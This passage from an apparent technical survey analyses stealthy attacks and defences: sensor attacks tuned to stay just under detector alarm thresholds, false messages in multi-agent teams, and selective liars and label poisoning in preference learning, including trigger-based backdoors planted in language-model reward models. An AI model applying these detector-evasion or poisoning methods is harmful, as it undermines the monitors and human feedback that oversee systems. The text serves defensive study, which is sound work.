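| Controller | Detector | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Stayed hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Without memory | 16.8 °C | 18.1 °C | Yes |
| Standard | With memory | 4.8 °C | 3.6 °C | Yes |
| With integral action | With memory | 9.1 °C | 14.1 °C | No |
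| Standard, with injected noise | Without memory | 18.3 °C | 17.8 °C | No |

The detector without memory, a chi-squared test, scales the current residual by its normal variation and raises an alarm if the squared length exceeds 5.99. The detector with memory keeps a running average of the scaled residuals:

mₜ = 0.2 rₜ + 0.8 mₜ₋₁

It raises an alarm if 9‖mₜ‖² exceeds 4.39. The factor 9 is there because averaging reduces the variance of random noise to a ninth.

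This average is sensitive to a steady push, like the sums of residuals that expose a drifting position report. A constant residual can reach a length of 2.45 before it triggers the detector without memory, but only 0.70 before it triggers the one with memory. These limits differ by a factor of 3.5, as do the predicted temperature rises. The measured rises differed by a factor of five.

If the noise were Gaussian, both thresholds would give a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, which few operators would tolerate. The detector without memory would need a threshold of about 22.7 to give one false alarm per day. The largest constant residual that passes would then nearly double, and so would the predicted temperature rise.

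Umsonst and Sandberg also note that during the hidden attacks, the detector's output stayed almost constant at the threshold. Anyone watching the chart would have become suspicious. This weakness is specific to their attack, which only had to avoid alarms. An attacker could imitate the usual fluctuations, as theirs did while working out the detector's internal value, but the attack would then have a smaller effect.

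A test that uses the entire history of residuals has more information than the chi-squared test. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, propose one that compares how likely the history is with and without a suspected attack. They also work out the best attacks against it, which do less damage in exchange for stealth, so the test makes hiding harder but not impossible.

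### Integral action

Many industrial controllers use integral action, which means they add up past errors and respond to the total. If a heater stays slightly too cold, the total grows and the controller raises the power until the error is gone.

It also gives the controller an internal value that an eavesdropper finds hard to reconstruct. The value is a running total that includes errors from before the attacker started listening, and their contribution never fades. After 1,800 seconds, the attacker's copy still differed from the controller's by enough to trigger alarms before the main attack began.

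In theory, an attacker who knew the exact statistics of the noise could still reconstruct the total. The defence worked partly because nobody had an accurate description of the real noise, which did not follow the statistics assumed in the controller's design. A serious drawback is that the controller also keeps adding up the false errors, so the temperature keeps climbing instead of settling at a new level. The measured rise was 14.1 °C, compared with 3.6 °C for the standard controller with the same detector. Integral action therefore makes the damage worse if nobody reacts to the alarm or if the attacker obtains the total in some other way.

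### Secret random signals

An operator can also create a secret on purpose. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks that the readings respond to it. If an attacker records an hour of normal readings and plays them back later, the recording contains the response to an old signal, which doesn't match the new one.

Umsonst and Sandberg tested a similar method, adding the random signal to the controller's internal values instead of its commands so that the attacker's copy would no longer match. This made the heater power slightly noisier and hardly affected the temperatures. When the main attack began, the detector's output crossed the threshold almost immediately. It averaged 6.34 during the attack, compared with the 2 that Gaussian noise alone would produce.

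But the attacker in this test made no allowance for the injected noise, despite knowing its statistics. The attack aimed for an output right at the alarm threshold of 5.99, so even the smallest error was bound to cause alarms. The average output of 6.34 implies that the attacker's errors added only about 0.35. If these errors were roughly Gaussian, an attacker who chose residuals about 30% smaller would have caused no more alarms than ordinary noise does and kept about 70% of the heating effect. A detector with memory would still have caught such a steady deviation, which is a good reason to combine the two defences.

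The method only works if the attacker can neither predict the random signal nor read it from the commands sent to the plant. The signal also continuously disturbs the plant, and can wear out some actuators if it is too strong. The method cannot detect an attacker who adds an offset to the true readings instead of replacing them, because those readings still contain the correct response. Random extra movements would therefore not have exposed the slow drift in the warehouse robot's position reports.

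Keeping the plant's design secret is a poor substitute for a watermark. In a simulation by ud din and colleagues, an attacker with no model of the vehicle and no knowledge of its estimator or detector still moved a car 2.51 m out of its lane without triggering any of five intrusion detectors. A plant's design also stays the same for years, so an attacker who learns it can keep using it, whereas a watermark changes at every step and its past values don't help the attacker.

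Li, Ding and colleagues propose that the plant and the control station send each other combinations of residuals from the plant's inputs and outputs over the network, instead of the commands and readings. This hides the raw data from eavesdroppers and helps to reveal attacks that a standard residual test is structurally unable to detect. An operator would have to change the equipment at both ends of the connection.

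### Rebuilding the controller

Some designers accept that certain attacks will stay hidden and try to reduce the harm. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, December 2025) presents such a method, tested on a simulated plant in which two upper water tanks drain into two lower ones. The controller uses two pumps to keep the lower tanks at the right levels, and originally it reads only those two levels.

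The upper levels are also useful because they determine how much water will soon reach the lower tanks. Huisman and colleagues add a weighted combination of the readings, Fy, to the controller's internal values and adjust its equations to match. Without noise or an attack, the rebuilt controller issues the same commands as the original. If one reading is false, the two controllers' commands differ because the rebuilt one relies on a different mix of sensors.

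They choose the weights F to minimize the size of an ellipsoid that contains every state a hidden attacker could bring about. They measure size as the sum of the squared lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The rebuilt controller reduces this size by 11%, from 85,360 to 75,785, when the attacker controls the sensor of the first lower tank, and by 16% when the attacker controls all four sensors. Because the lengths are squared, the typical distance that an attacker can push the plant falls by only 6 to 8%.

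In a simulated attack on the first lower tank's sensor, the rebuilt controller kept that tank and one upper tank closer to their proper levels, while the other two did slightly worse. The method does not worsen performance in normal operation, but its benefit under attack is modest and it shifts some of the risk to other tanks. It also needs an accurate linear model and sensors that measure physically related quantities. In this example, it used two more sensors than the original controller. The designer must decide in advance which sensors an attacker might control.

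The same calculation may be more useful for deciding which sensors to protect. An attack on one upper tank's sensor gives a region of size 1.28 with the original controller, which ignores that sensor. If the attacker also controls the second lower tank's sensor, the size rises to 561,965. An operator with a limited budget should therefore protect the lower tanks' sensors first.

Huisman and colleagues also show that a plant which changes over time may need fewer protected sensors than the pipe example suggests, because the untouched sensors only have to reveal, over time, the parts of the state that would not settle by themselves, rather than the entire state at once. In the water tanks everything settles, so the estimation error stays bounded even if all four readings are false, although the bound is large. An unstable plant needs trustworthy readings of its unstable parts.

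### Training against a hidden attacker

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to find robot behaviour that leaves a hidden attacker few opportunities. The attacker changes the robot's movements instead of its sensor readings, so both sides always know where the robot is.

The robot moves on a grid of 63 cells. It goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker sees every move the robot selects and can replace it with another. A single unexpected move could be a slip, so the detector raises an alarm only after two in a row. It then inspects the robot for the next two steps, closely enough to recognise any attack.

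During training, one learner controls the robot and another controls the attacker. The robot wins if it completes its task or if the detector exposes the attacker in time, and the attacker tries to prevent both. The robot learns to choose the move that gives the best result when the attacker makes its most harmful response.

In one task, the robot had to patrol two places with a single cell between them. The short route stayed within the safe area, but from the middle cell the attacker could push the robot east twice, into an unsafe cell, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The alarm would come too late, so the robot learned to take a much longer route. In another task, the attacker needed three pushes to get the robot into a danger zone and succeeded about half the time. The alarm came after the second push, but the attacker made the third anyway, accepting exposure for a good chance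 to win. In both tasks, the attacker often did nothing early on, to save the one odd move that the detector allows.

This security makes the robot's route longer on every trip, even when no one is attacking. Training took 512,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each for only 63 cells, and the study did not include a physical robot. The detector also requires frequent close inspections. With a 20% chance of slipping, the robot makes two unexpected moves in a row about every 30 steps even without an attack, and the system must inspect closely each time.

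The attacker can't act unnoticed during these inspections, so the robot could gain by seeking out places where it was likely to slip and cause a false alarm. Bozkurt and colleagues reduced this incentive by discounting later rewards more heavily, which makes waiting for an alarm less attractive. The plan still depends on the detector, because an attacker who didn't have to hide could push the robot at every step, and even the long route would then pass too close to danger.

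## Agent teams that act on the majority of their messages

In the pipe network, an operator could rule out hidden attacks by protecting enough meters. A team of agents may have no protected source, but an attacker will usually control only some of its many sources, so an agent can try to follow the majority of its messages.

### Reports that the receiver can't check

Agents exchange messages because each one observes only part of its surroundings. In the simulated game FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors each look for food of their own colour. An agent that finds blue food tells the blue agent where the food is, which saves a long search.

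The blue agent needs this report because it can't observe that place, so it has nothing to compare the report with. A false location has the same format as a true one and fits everything the blue agent has observed. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), agents estimate how reliable each message is and give less weight to doubtful ones. The method is less robust when messages carry unique information, because it is then hard for agents to judge how reliable those messages are.

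In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) simulated up to 20 cars at four intersections. The cars shared their observations, and each could only stop or go. The attacker knew the whole system and altered messages to one car at a time, in about a quarter of the steps. When the attacker chose the car and the moment to do the most harm, the average number of collisions per episode rose from 0.14 to 13.6. With a selection rule from earlier work, the attacker changed the victim's action just as reliably, but the average was only 0.17. Since there were only two actions, the difference came from which car the attacker misled and when.

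The same attack had almost no effect on cars that had learned to communicate in four short codes. But each code was a pair of numbers that could be 1 or −1, and the perturbation budget allowed a total change of 1, only half the distance between the nearest codes. An attacker who could replace one code with another might therefore do much more harm.

### A filter, and an attacker trained against it

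Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tried to repair false messages before they reached the agents. In their filter, a detector network estimates how likely each message is to be false, and a reconstructor network replaces suspicious messages with an estimate of the original. They trained the filter on data that identified the false messages and included the originals.

The attacker controlled one agent's messages, but that agent otherwise behaved normally. The attacker used reinforcement learning to find which changes to the messages lowered the team's return, and was penalized for straying far from the original message.

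In one test, three predators hunted six prey on a small grid, and at least two predators had to act together to catch one. Random noise in the messages did little harm. The trained attacker cut the team's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. Xue and colleagues then froze the attacker and trained the filter, which restored the return almost to normal.

Next they froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The return fell again, by about 30% and 20% in the two versions, so the attacker regained well over half of the original damage. The filter had learned to recognise one attacker's messages, and the retrained attacker had no reason to send similar ones.

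Their remedy treats attack and defence as a game. In each round, they train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers. They then compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither side could gain by switching alone. This improved the team's result by 2% to 11% over a single filter in all six settings they report for one attacker. The defence is still empirical, with no bound on what an attacker outside the training mixture could do.

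### Acting on every pair of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind SHIFT, gave such a bound in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. Their defence, the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), limits how many votes a few false messages can influence, so it doesn't need to identify them.

In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages per step. During training, with no attacker present, the agent picks k of them at random and learns to act on those k messages and its own observations. Once deployed, it runs the same policy on every subset of k messages and gets one proposed action from each. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as compass directions, it takes the one with the most votes. If an action consists of numbers, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each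 number across the proposals.

With nine agents and k = 2, the eight messages form 28 pairs. Suppose two of the senders are liars, whose messages the attacker controls. The other six messages form 15 clean pairs, and the remaining 13 pairs each contain at least one false message. With three liars, only 10 pairs are clean and 18 are contaminated.

The guarantee for the median requires more than half of the subsets to be clean. If f is the number of false messages, the condition is

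(N − 1 − f choose k) > ½ (N − 1 choose k)

Suppose the 15 clean pairs propose speeds between 40 and 50 km/h, and the attacker gets the other 13 to propose 200. The median of the 28 values is halfway between the 14th and 15th smallest. Both come from clean pairs, so the agent drives at no more than 50. With three liars, both middle values come from contaminated pairs, and the agent drives at 200.

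The choice of k determines how many liars the agent can tolerate. The table shows the number of clean subsets for eight messages.

| k | All subsets | Clean, one liar | Clean, two liars | Clean, three liars | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

With a smaller k, the team tolerates more liars, but each vote uses less information. In FoodCollector, agents with a larger k earned more reward when nobody attacked.

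The number of subsets also grows quickly. With 30 agents and three liars, k can be at most 5, and at that size an agent would have to run its policy 118,755 times per step. Sun and colleagues suggest using a random sample of the subsets in such cases, which makes the guarantee probabilistic and considerably weaker over a long episode. If each step were safe with 99% probability, all 200 steps of a FoodCollector episode would be safe only 13% of the time.

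### A separate threshold for votes

When agents choose from a list of actions, a majority of clean subsets is not enough. South wins if all 13 contaminated pairs vote for it while the 15 clean pairs split, with six voting for north, five for east and four for west.

The guarantee therefore requires the winning action to have more votes than there are contaminated subsets:

votes for the winner > (N − 1 choose k) − (N − 1 − f choose k)

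With two liars among eight senders, the winner needs at least 14 votes. Only 13 can come from contaminated pairs, so at least one clean pair must have voted for it. The agent can check whether the guarantee applies by counting the votes at every step, provided it has the right upper limit for f.

This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because 13 contaminated pairs and one clean pair also make 14 votes, so an action that only one clean pair supports can win. The certificate for the return is therefore a worst-case bound. If both conditions hold at every step, the return can't fall below the lowest the agent could get without an attack by acting on the least helpful subset of true messages at every step.

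For numerical actions, the guarantee keeps each number between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets propose. This is usually sensible, but if some clean pairs suggest passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may lead straight into it. Sun and colleagues account for this by subtracting an allowance from the return that the trained policy would earn without an attack:

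(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions within the permitted range. ε_P measures how differently two such actions can affect the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2, and V_max is the largest possible size of the return. If γ is 0.9, V_max is 10, and ε_R and ε_P are both only 0.1, the allowance is 10, equal to V_max. The certificate then guarantees little, although the agent may do well in practice.

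Certificates for altered sensor inputs typically assume a limit on how much each reading can change. AME instead assumes a limit on how many messages are false. The attacker can rewrite a message completely and choose different messages at every step.

### Tests with up to three liars

Sun and colleagues tested AME in two simulations, FoodCollector and InventoryManager. In FoodCollector, an agent loses 0.5 points per step until it has eaten all its food. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and lose points when their stock doesn't match demand. Each distributor sees only its own customers' requests, so the distributors share them to estimate overall demand. Sun and colleagues used k = 2 in both simulations, which guarantees the median against at most two liars.

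Some attackers followed fixed rules. In FoodCollector, they filled their messages with random extreme values. In InventoryManager, they shuffled the demand figures or reported popular products as unpopular and vice versa. Other attackers used reinforcement learning to find the messages that lowered the victim's reward the most.

With one or two teammates sending false messages, agents using AME earned about as much reward as they did without an attack. Agents without a defence earned much less, and under strong learned attacks they sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages at all. Adversarial training didn't help. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't adapt because the false messages could come from any teammate and differ greatly from the true ones.

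AME also did better than both alternatives against three liars. Unlike the proof for the median, which covers every possible attacker when there are one or two liars, this result depends on how good the tested attackers were. In FoodCollector, the learned attackers used the same training settings as the agents, so attackers tuned to each defence, like those of Andam and colleagues, might do more damage.

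Attackers who don't coordinate are much less dangerous than worst-case attackers. In another test, nine agents each looked at small patches of a handwritten digit and shared what they had learned. AME still classified the digits well when six of the eight messages were random, presumably because random messages rarely push the votes towards the same wrong answer.

### When only one teammate knows

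AME assumes that honest messages overlap enough to lead to similar actions. Suppose only one robot in a warehouse fleet has seen that a corridor is blocked. Its message appears in just 7 of the 28 pairs that a teammate considers, so it can affect only seven votes, the same limit that applies to a single liar. The other 21 pairs contain no warning, and the teammate will probably drive into the corridor.

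Removing suspicious messages beforehand could make this worse. To find them, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the action each message leads to with the median action. In a trial with two hacked and six honest agents, the hacked agents' messages led to actions further from the median. But a message from the only robot that knows about the blocked corridor would also lead to an action far from the median, so it could be removed too.

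Teams that communicate selectively have a related problem. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AME with two methods for learning which agents should exchange messages. With one method, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the messages. A learned attack cut that team's win rate in the strategy game StarCraft II from 81.2% to 27.8%. AME raised it to only 37.6%, and Xue and colleagues' filter raised it to 33.2%. Across both methods and four tasks, AME added 3 to 14 percentage points.

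Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which trains an adversary to block the channels the team depends on most and then retrains the team to manage without them. Their defence added 25 to 36 points under the same attacks.

The results don't contradict AME's certificate, which applies only if fewer than half of an agent's messages are false. If an agent hears from only two teammates, the certificate doesn't cover even one false message, because that is half the total. Spreading information over more channels could therefore help AME too, by giving each agent more independent reports to compare.

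### One source behind many messages

Sun and colleagues justify the limit on false messages by the effort an attacker needs to hack each agent or channel, but a single break-in can falsify several messages. Suppose four of the eight teammates get their positions from the same map server. An attacker who alters the server's data falsifies four messages at once and leaves only 6 of the 28 pairs clean. Even k = 1 fails, because exactly half of the messages are false. The four robots and their channels have not been hacked, so checking them individually would not reveal the attack.

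A GPS transmitter that misleads every drone in an area has the same effect. A software flaw may too, because a fleet often runs identical programs, so an attacker who can break into one robot can probably break into the others.

The limit should therefore apply to sources that an attacker has to corrupt separately, not to messages. In the map example, the four messages that depend on the server count as one source, and the other four teammates, if they are truly independent, count as four more. An agent that takes one report from each of the five sources can tolerate two corrupted ones with k = 1. The price is that it ignores some information, and the designer has to know which sources are connected. (Weighting sources by their past reliability, as one might with human experts, doesn't solve this by itself, because a shared source can be accurate for months before anyone attacks it.)

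An attacker may also invent teammates, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If an agent receives eight honest messages and uses k = 2, three invented teammates bring the number of pairs to 55, and the 28 clean pairs are still a majority. A fourth brings the number to 66, and the clean pairs are no longer a majority. With k = 1, the attacker needs eight invented teammates to remove the clean majority.

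Giving each genuine robot a cryptographic key prevents an attacker from adding fake robots to the team, if someone controls who gets a key. Keys don't help against a hacked robot, which can sign false messages with its own key.

### Three filters and one observation

Similar questions arise when a single agent combines several defences or policies. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble of three input filters with a single policy on simulated driving. One filter adds random noise to the observation, another passes it through an autoencoder, and the third keeps only its main patterns of variation (principal component analysis). The agent averages the three results and gives the average to its policy.

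In a highway simulation, the attack cut the mean reward from 30.6 to 5.9 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. No single filter brought the reward above 7.2, but combining the filters raised it to 18.4 and lowered the collision rate to 0.09. In a simpler task, merging into traffic, the combination raised the reward from 2.9 to 11.5, close to the 11.9 achieved without the attack.

However, the attacker in these tests did not account for the filters. Mohan and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every number in the observation by the same small amount, in whichever direction most disrupts the policy. They computed these directions for the policy alone. An adaptive attacker would compute them for the filters and the policy together, much as Tramèr and colleagues attacked three voting networks together.

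The average is also easy to influence. The noise filter adds noise but leaves the attacker's change in place. Even if the other two filters removed the change completely, a third of it would still reach the policy, ignoring the noise and any clipping at the ends of the scale. An attacker with three times the perturbation budget could offset that reduction. Taking the median of the three results would be safer, but only if an attack misled no more than one filter at a time.

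All three filters receive the same altered observation, so their agreement is no more independent than agreement among four robots that share one map server. The filters would also fail to correct a believable false scene, for the same reason that cleaning fails against SHIFT.

An ensemble of separate policies has the same weakness when they all act on one camera. Corrupting that camera contaminates every vote, so AME's proof doesn't apply however many policies there are. The proof would apply to the median of five policies with a separate sensor each, if the attacker could corrupt at most two sensors and each policy could drive acceptably with its own sensor alone.

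## Learning from several experts when one lies selectively

False feedback during training can do lasting harm, whereas false messages mislead an agent only while they keep arriving. An agent trained on false feedback can learn a bad policy and keep following it even when all its observations are true.

This feedback often comes from people. Considerate driving is hard to write as a formula, but most drivers can watch two short recordings and say which they prefer. In preference-based reinforcement learning, experts compare pairs of behaviours, the designer fits a reward model (usually a neural network) to their answers, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. The experts then compare newer behaviours, and the cycle repeats. A mistake in the reward model therefore also affects which behaviours the experts see next.

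### From comparisons to rewards

The usual link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. If R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of two behaviours, the probability that an expert prefers i is

P(i over j) = e^R(i) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j)) = σ(R(i) − R(j))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An expert picks at random if the rewards are equal, prefers the better behaviour 73% of the time if they differ by 1, and 90% of the time if they differ by 2.2. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards until the experts' actual answers are as probable as possible.

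The formula treats all experts alike. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, January 2026) adds a trust value αₖ for each expert k:

P(expert k prefers i) = σ(αₖ (R(i) − R(j)))

A positive value means the expert tends to prefer the better behaviour. If the value is near zero, the expert's answers are close to random and hardly affect the rewards. If it is negative, the formula predicts the expert will prefer the worse behaviour, so each answer counts as evidence that the behaviour the expert rejected is better.

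Nobody tells the program which expert is which. It adjusts the rewards and the trust values together, and each answer changes the expert's trust in proportion to

(y − σ(αₖΔ)) Δ

Here Δ is the current reward difference R(i) − R(j), and y is 1 if the expert preferred i and 0 otherwise. When trust is zero and Δ is 1, an answer that agrees with the current rewards contributes +0.5 and one that disagrees contributes −0.5. Trust therefore rises for experts who usually agree with the current rewards, stays near zero for those who guess, and turns negative for those who consistently report the opposite.

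But the current rewards may be wrong. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, all the probabilities stay the same, so we can't tell from the answers alone which version is right. An agent trained on the reversed version would seek out what the honest experts dislike. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with all rewards at zero and all experts equally trusted, so that early training follows the larger group. The method therefore needs more reliable experts than adversarial ones, and unlike the certified votes of agent teams, it gives no bound on the harm a lying minority can do.

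### Consistent and occasional liars

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with each simulated expert comparing a separate set of 256 pairs. With three reliable experts and one adversary, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. Average trust, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the adversary. When training started from large random rewards instead, only 36% of runs found the right direction. With three adversaries and one reliable expert, the method learned the reversed reward every time.

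They then trained simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts always favoured the worse behaviour. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as with RIME, a method that filters out doubtful answers. With a method that weighted all experts equally, the success rate stayed near zero. An arm trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time.

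A consistent liar can be more useful than someone who guesses. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two guessers, and a fifth expert, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when the fifth was an adversary and 263 when the fifth was another guesser. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

When experts lied only some of the time, the method reduced their influence but did not invert their answers. An expert who reversed half of the answers at random ended up with a trust near zero, and one who reversed a quarter kept a slightly positive trust.

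The lies in these tests were about randomly chosen comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues did not test a liar who chooses which comparisons to lie about. They acknowledge that a single trust value can't represent reliability that varies with the situation, and they leave context-dependent trust to future work.

### A liar who is right 95% of the time

Suppose four experts answer the same 1,000 comparisons, and 50 of these are critical because they determine whether a delivery robot learns to stop for people. Three of them are honest and err independently 10% of the time. The fourth lies on the 50 critical comparisons and answers the other 950 correctly.

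A standard weight for an expert's vote is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of the expert's answers that are right. Each honest expert is right 90% of the time and gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. The liar gets the largest weight, ln 19 = 2.94, because it is right 95% of the time.

On a critical comparison, the three honest experts outvote the liar by 6.59 to 2.94 if they are all right. If one errs, the liar wins by 5.14 to 4.39, and the probability that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Without the liar, the three would get only 2.8% of the critical comparisons wrong. The table shows the expected number of wrong results.

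| Comparisons | Honest three alone | All four, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 26.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 critical | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| Total | 28.0 | 14.5 |

The lying expert nearly halves the total number of mistakes, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would want this expert on the panel.

The designer rarely knows the true answers, which helps the liar further. If the program scores experts against the result of the weighted vote, every lie that wins the vote counts as correct. The liar's measured accuracy then rises to 96.3%, and the honest experts' falls slightly below 90%.

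Researchers in crowdsourcing, where many online workers label data, identified this problem some time ago. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) describes workers who answer some tasks reliably to look normal and give wrong answers on the tasks they target. Fang, Sun and colleagues attacked a method that weights each worker by the logarithm of the ratio of everyone's total error to the worker's own, in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021). In the example, that formula gives the liar a weight of 1.95 and each honest expert 1.25, and the lie again wins whenever one honest expert errs.

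Trust learned by Hosseini and colleagues' formula would behave similarly, with two differences. If every comparison had a true reward difference of 1, the best-fitting trust values would be exactly 2.94 and 2.20, but their program also limits the values so that reliable experts end up with similar influence, which reduces the liar's advantage. Answers about larger reward differences also change trust more. If the rewards were already correct, the liar's trust would fall below that of the honest experts if the critical differences were more than about twice the ordinary ones, and would turn negative only if they were more than 19 times as large.

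Negative trust also gives attackers an opening. Suppose the fourth expert lies on the 950 ordinary comparisons and tells the truth on the critical 50. This expert's weight is −2.94, so the program inverts the 50 true answers, and they do exactly as much harm as the lies did. Ignoring consistent liars would prevent this but would also lose the information that inversion recovers.

Many recent methods also use one number per person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) averages an annotator's estimated accuracy over the possible true answers, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes an annotator takes the same care with every sample. *REALM* (2026) learns an expertise value for each annotator without known answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen tests, but on a task with only two possible answers, as in a preference comparison, it estimated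 a reliable annotator's expertise at just 0.28.

### Poisoned preferences in language models

Developers of language models also use human preferences to teach a model which of two replies is better. The liar in the example corrupts 50 of 4,000 answers, or 1.25%. *SAFER* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which smaller percentages were enough. In one, attackers planted a harmful hidden behaviour by adding 0.5% poisoned preferences, and in another, attackers manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels.

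Some of these attacks are selective, like the fourth expert. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoned comparisons train the reward model to give higher rewards to compliance with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Tests on prompts without the trigger would not reveal this.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how an attacker could choose which preference labels to reverse. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. For a simplified class of policies, reversing a given label pushes training in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the policy's current parameters. The attacker therefore looks for a set of reversals whose combined push leads to a chosen target policy. Finding the smallest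 such set is computationally hard in general, so the paper presents two approximate methods.

### Trust that varies with context

In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman pointed out that the reliability of feedback depends on both the teacher and the part of the task. A program could therefore learn a separate trust value for each expert in each context. In the example, the benefit depends on how closely the context matches the critical comparisons. The table assumes that one context contains all 50 of these comparisons and that a coin toss decides ties.

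| Comparisons in the context | Liar's accuracy there | Liar's weight | Critical comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 2.94 | 27.1% |
| 500 | 90% | 2.20 | 15.0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 0% | Strongly negative | At most 0.1% |

The liar keeps an advantage as long as lies are rarer in the context than honest mistakes. Below 500 comparisons, the liar has less weight than an honest expert, and one honest error is no longer enough for the lie to win.

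Very small contexts cause errors of their own. If the designer divides the 1,000 comparisons into 200 contexts of five, an honest expert will get at least three of the five wrong in 0.86% of contexts. With three honest experts, that happens about five times, and each time the program would invert an honest expert's answers.

A harder problem is that the designer has to know which situations belong together, and a domain-aware liar may lie in cases that look ordinary to the designer. *PrefMoE*, a reward-learning method from 2026, learns several specialised reward models and combines them according to the behaviour being compared, but it does not tie reliability to the person who answered. Czempin and colleagues (2025), whose work Hosseini and colleagues describe, learned expertise values that depend on both the annotator and the situation. They assumed no annotator was adversarial, did not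 allow negative values, and used a trusted set of answers to choose the final model.

Checking whether an expert's advice is consistent within a context doesn't catch an expert who lies every time that context occurs. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) lets an agent reuse stored advice only if the advice from similar past situations agrees. This should filter out occasional mistakes, and the paper's simulated advisers were right 90% or 100% of the time.

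### Disguised questions with known answers

A designer can mix in comparisons whose answers are already known and see which experts get them wrong. If these test questions are a random sample of the 1,000, they measure overall accuracy, and the liar is more accurate overall than any honest expert. Asking more of them only strengthens the evidence that the liar is reliable.

Test questions drawn from the critical cases work much better. On a test of ten such questions, the liar gets all ten wrong, while an honest expert gets five or more wrong only 0.16% of the time. To match an honest expert's record, the liar would have to lie on only about a tenth of the critical comparisons, or five instead of 50.

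This works only if the liar can't recognise the test questions. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) states that a malicious worker can't answer probe tasks differently if workers don't know which tasks are probes. Reusing the same few questions would soon let the liar recognise them. The designer also needs reliable answers to critical comparisons, and must know what makes a comparison critical. For example, a designer who doesn't know a secret trigger phrase can't write a test question for it.

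*Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) relies on a related idea to design payments that reward honest work. It groups similar tasks so that workers have no reason to treat some differently from others, but a selective liar does have such a reason.

### Extra checking

A designer who knows which comparisons are critical can have more people answer them, but it takes many extra votes to overcome the liar's large weight. With two more honest experts, the lie still wins 8.1% of the time. With four more, who together give 200 extra answers to counter 50 lies, the rate falls to 2.6%, about the error rate of the original three without the liar.

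Disagreement among the experts can show which comparisons to review, even if nobody knows which ones are critical. On average, the four experts disagree on 307 of the 1,000 comparisons, and these include 99.9% of the critical ones. A trusted reviewer who settled all 307 correctly would remove nearly every lie, but would have to check almost a third of the data. This method also requires several experts to answer the same comparisons, whereas in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments each expert answered a separate set.

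*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) gives a method that uses a small amount of trusted work to select items from crowd ratings, even if most workers are malicious and cooperate. The person who needs the ratings has to rate some items personally, but the number does not grow with the size of the crowd. However, the guarantee concerns the average quality of the selected items, and in the example the average improved while the critical comparisons got much worse.

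A program can also choose whom to ask. Freedman et al. (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, found that choosing when to ask and which teacher to ask outperformed their baselines in paper recommendation and vaccine testing. If one teacher lies selectively, a program that sends its most important questions to the teacher with the best overall record would send them to the liar.

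### Limiting one person's influence

The simplest limit gives every expert an equal vote. The liar then gains nothing from a good record. But if one honest expert errs on a critical comparison, the vote is tied two to two. If a coin toss breaks ties, 15.0% of the critical results are wrong.

Sending ties to a trusted reviewer brings this down to 2.8%, the same as if the liar had not taken part. The reviewer sees only about 38 comparisons, 12 of them critical, and nobody needs to know in advance which ones are critical. This remedy gives the most protection for the least work of any in this example.

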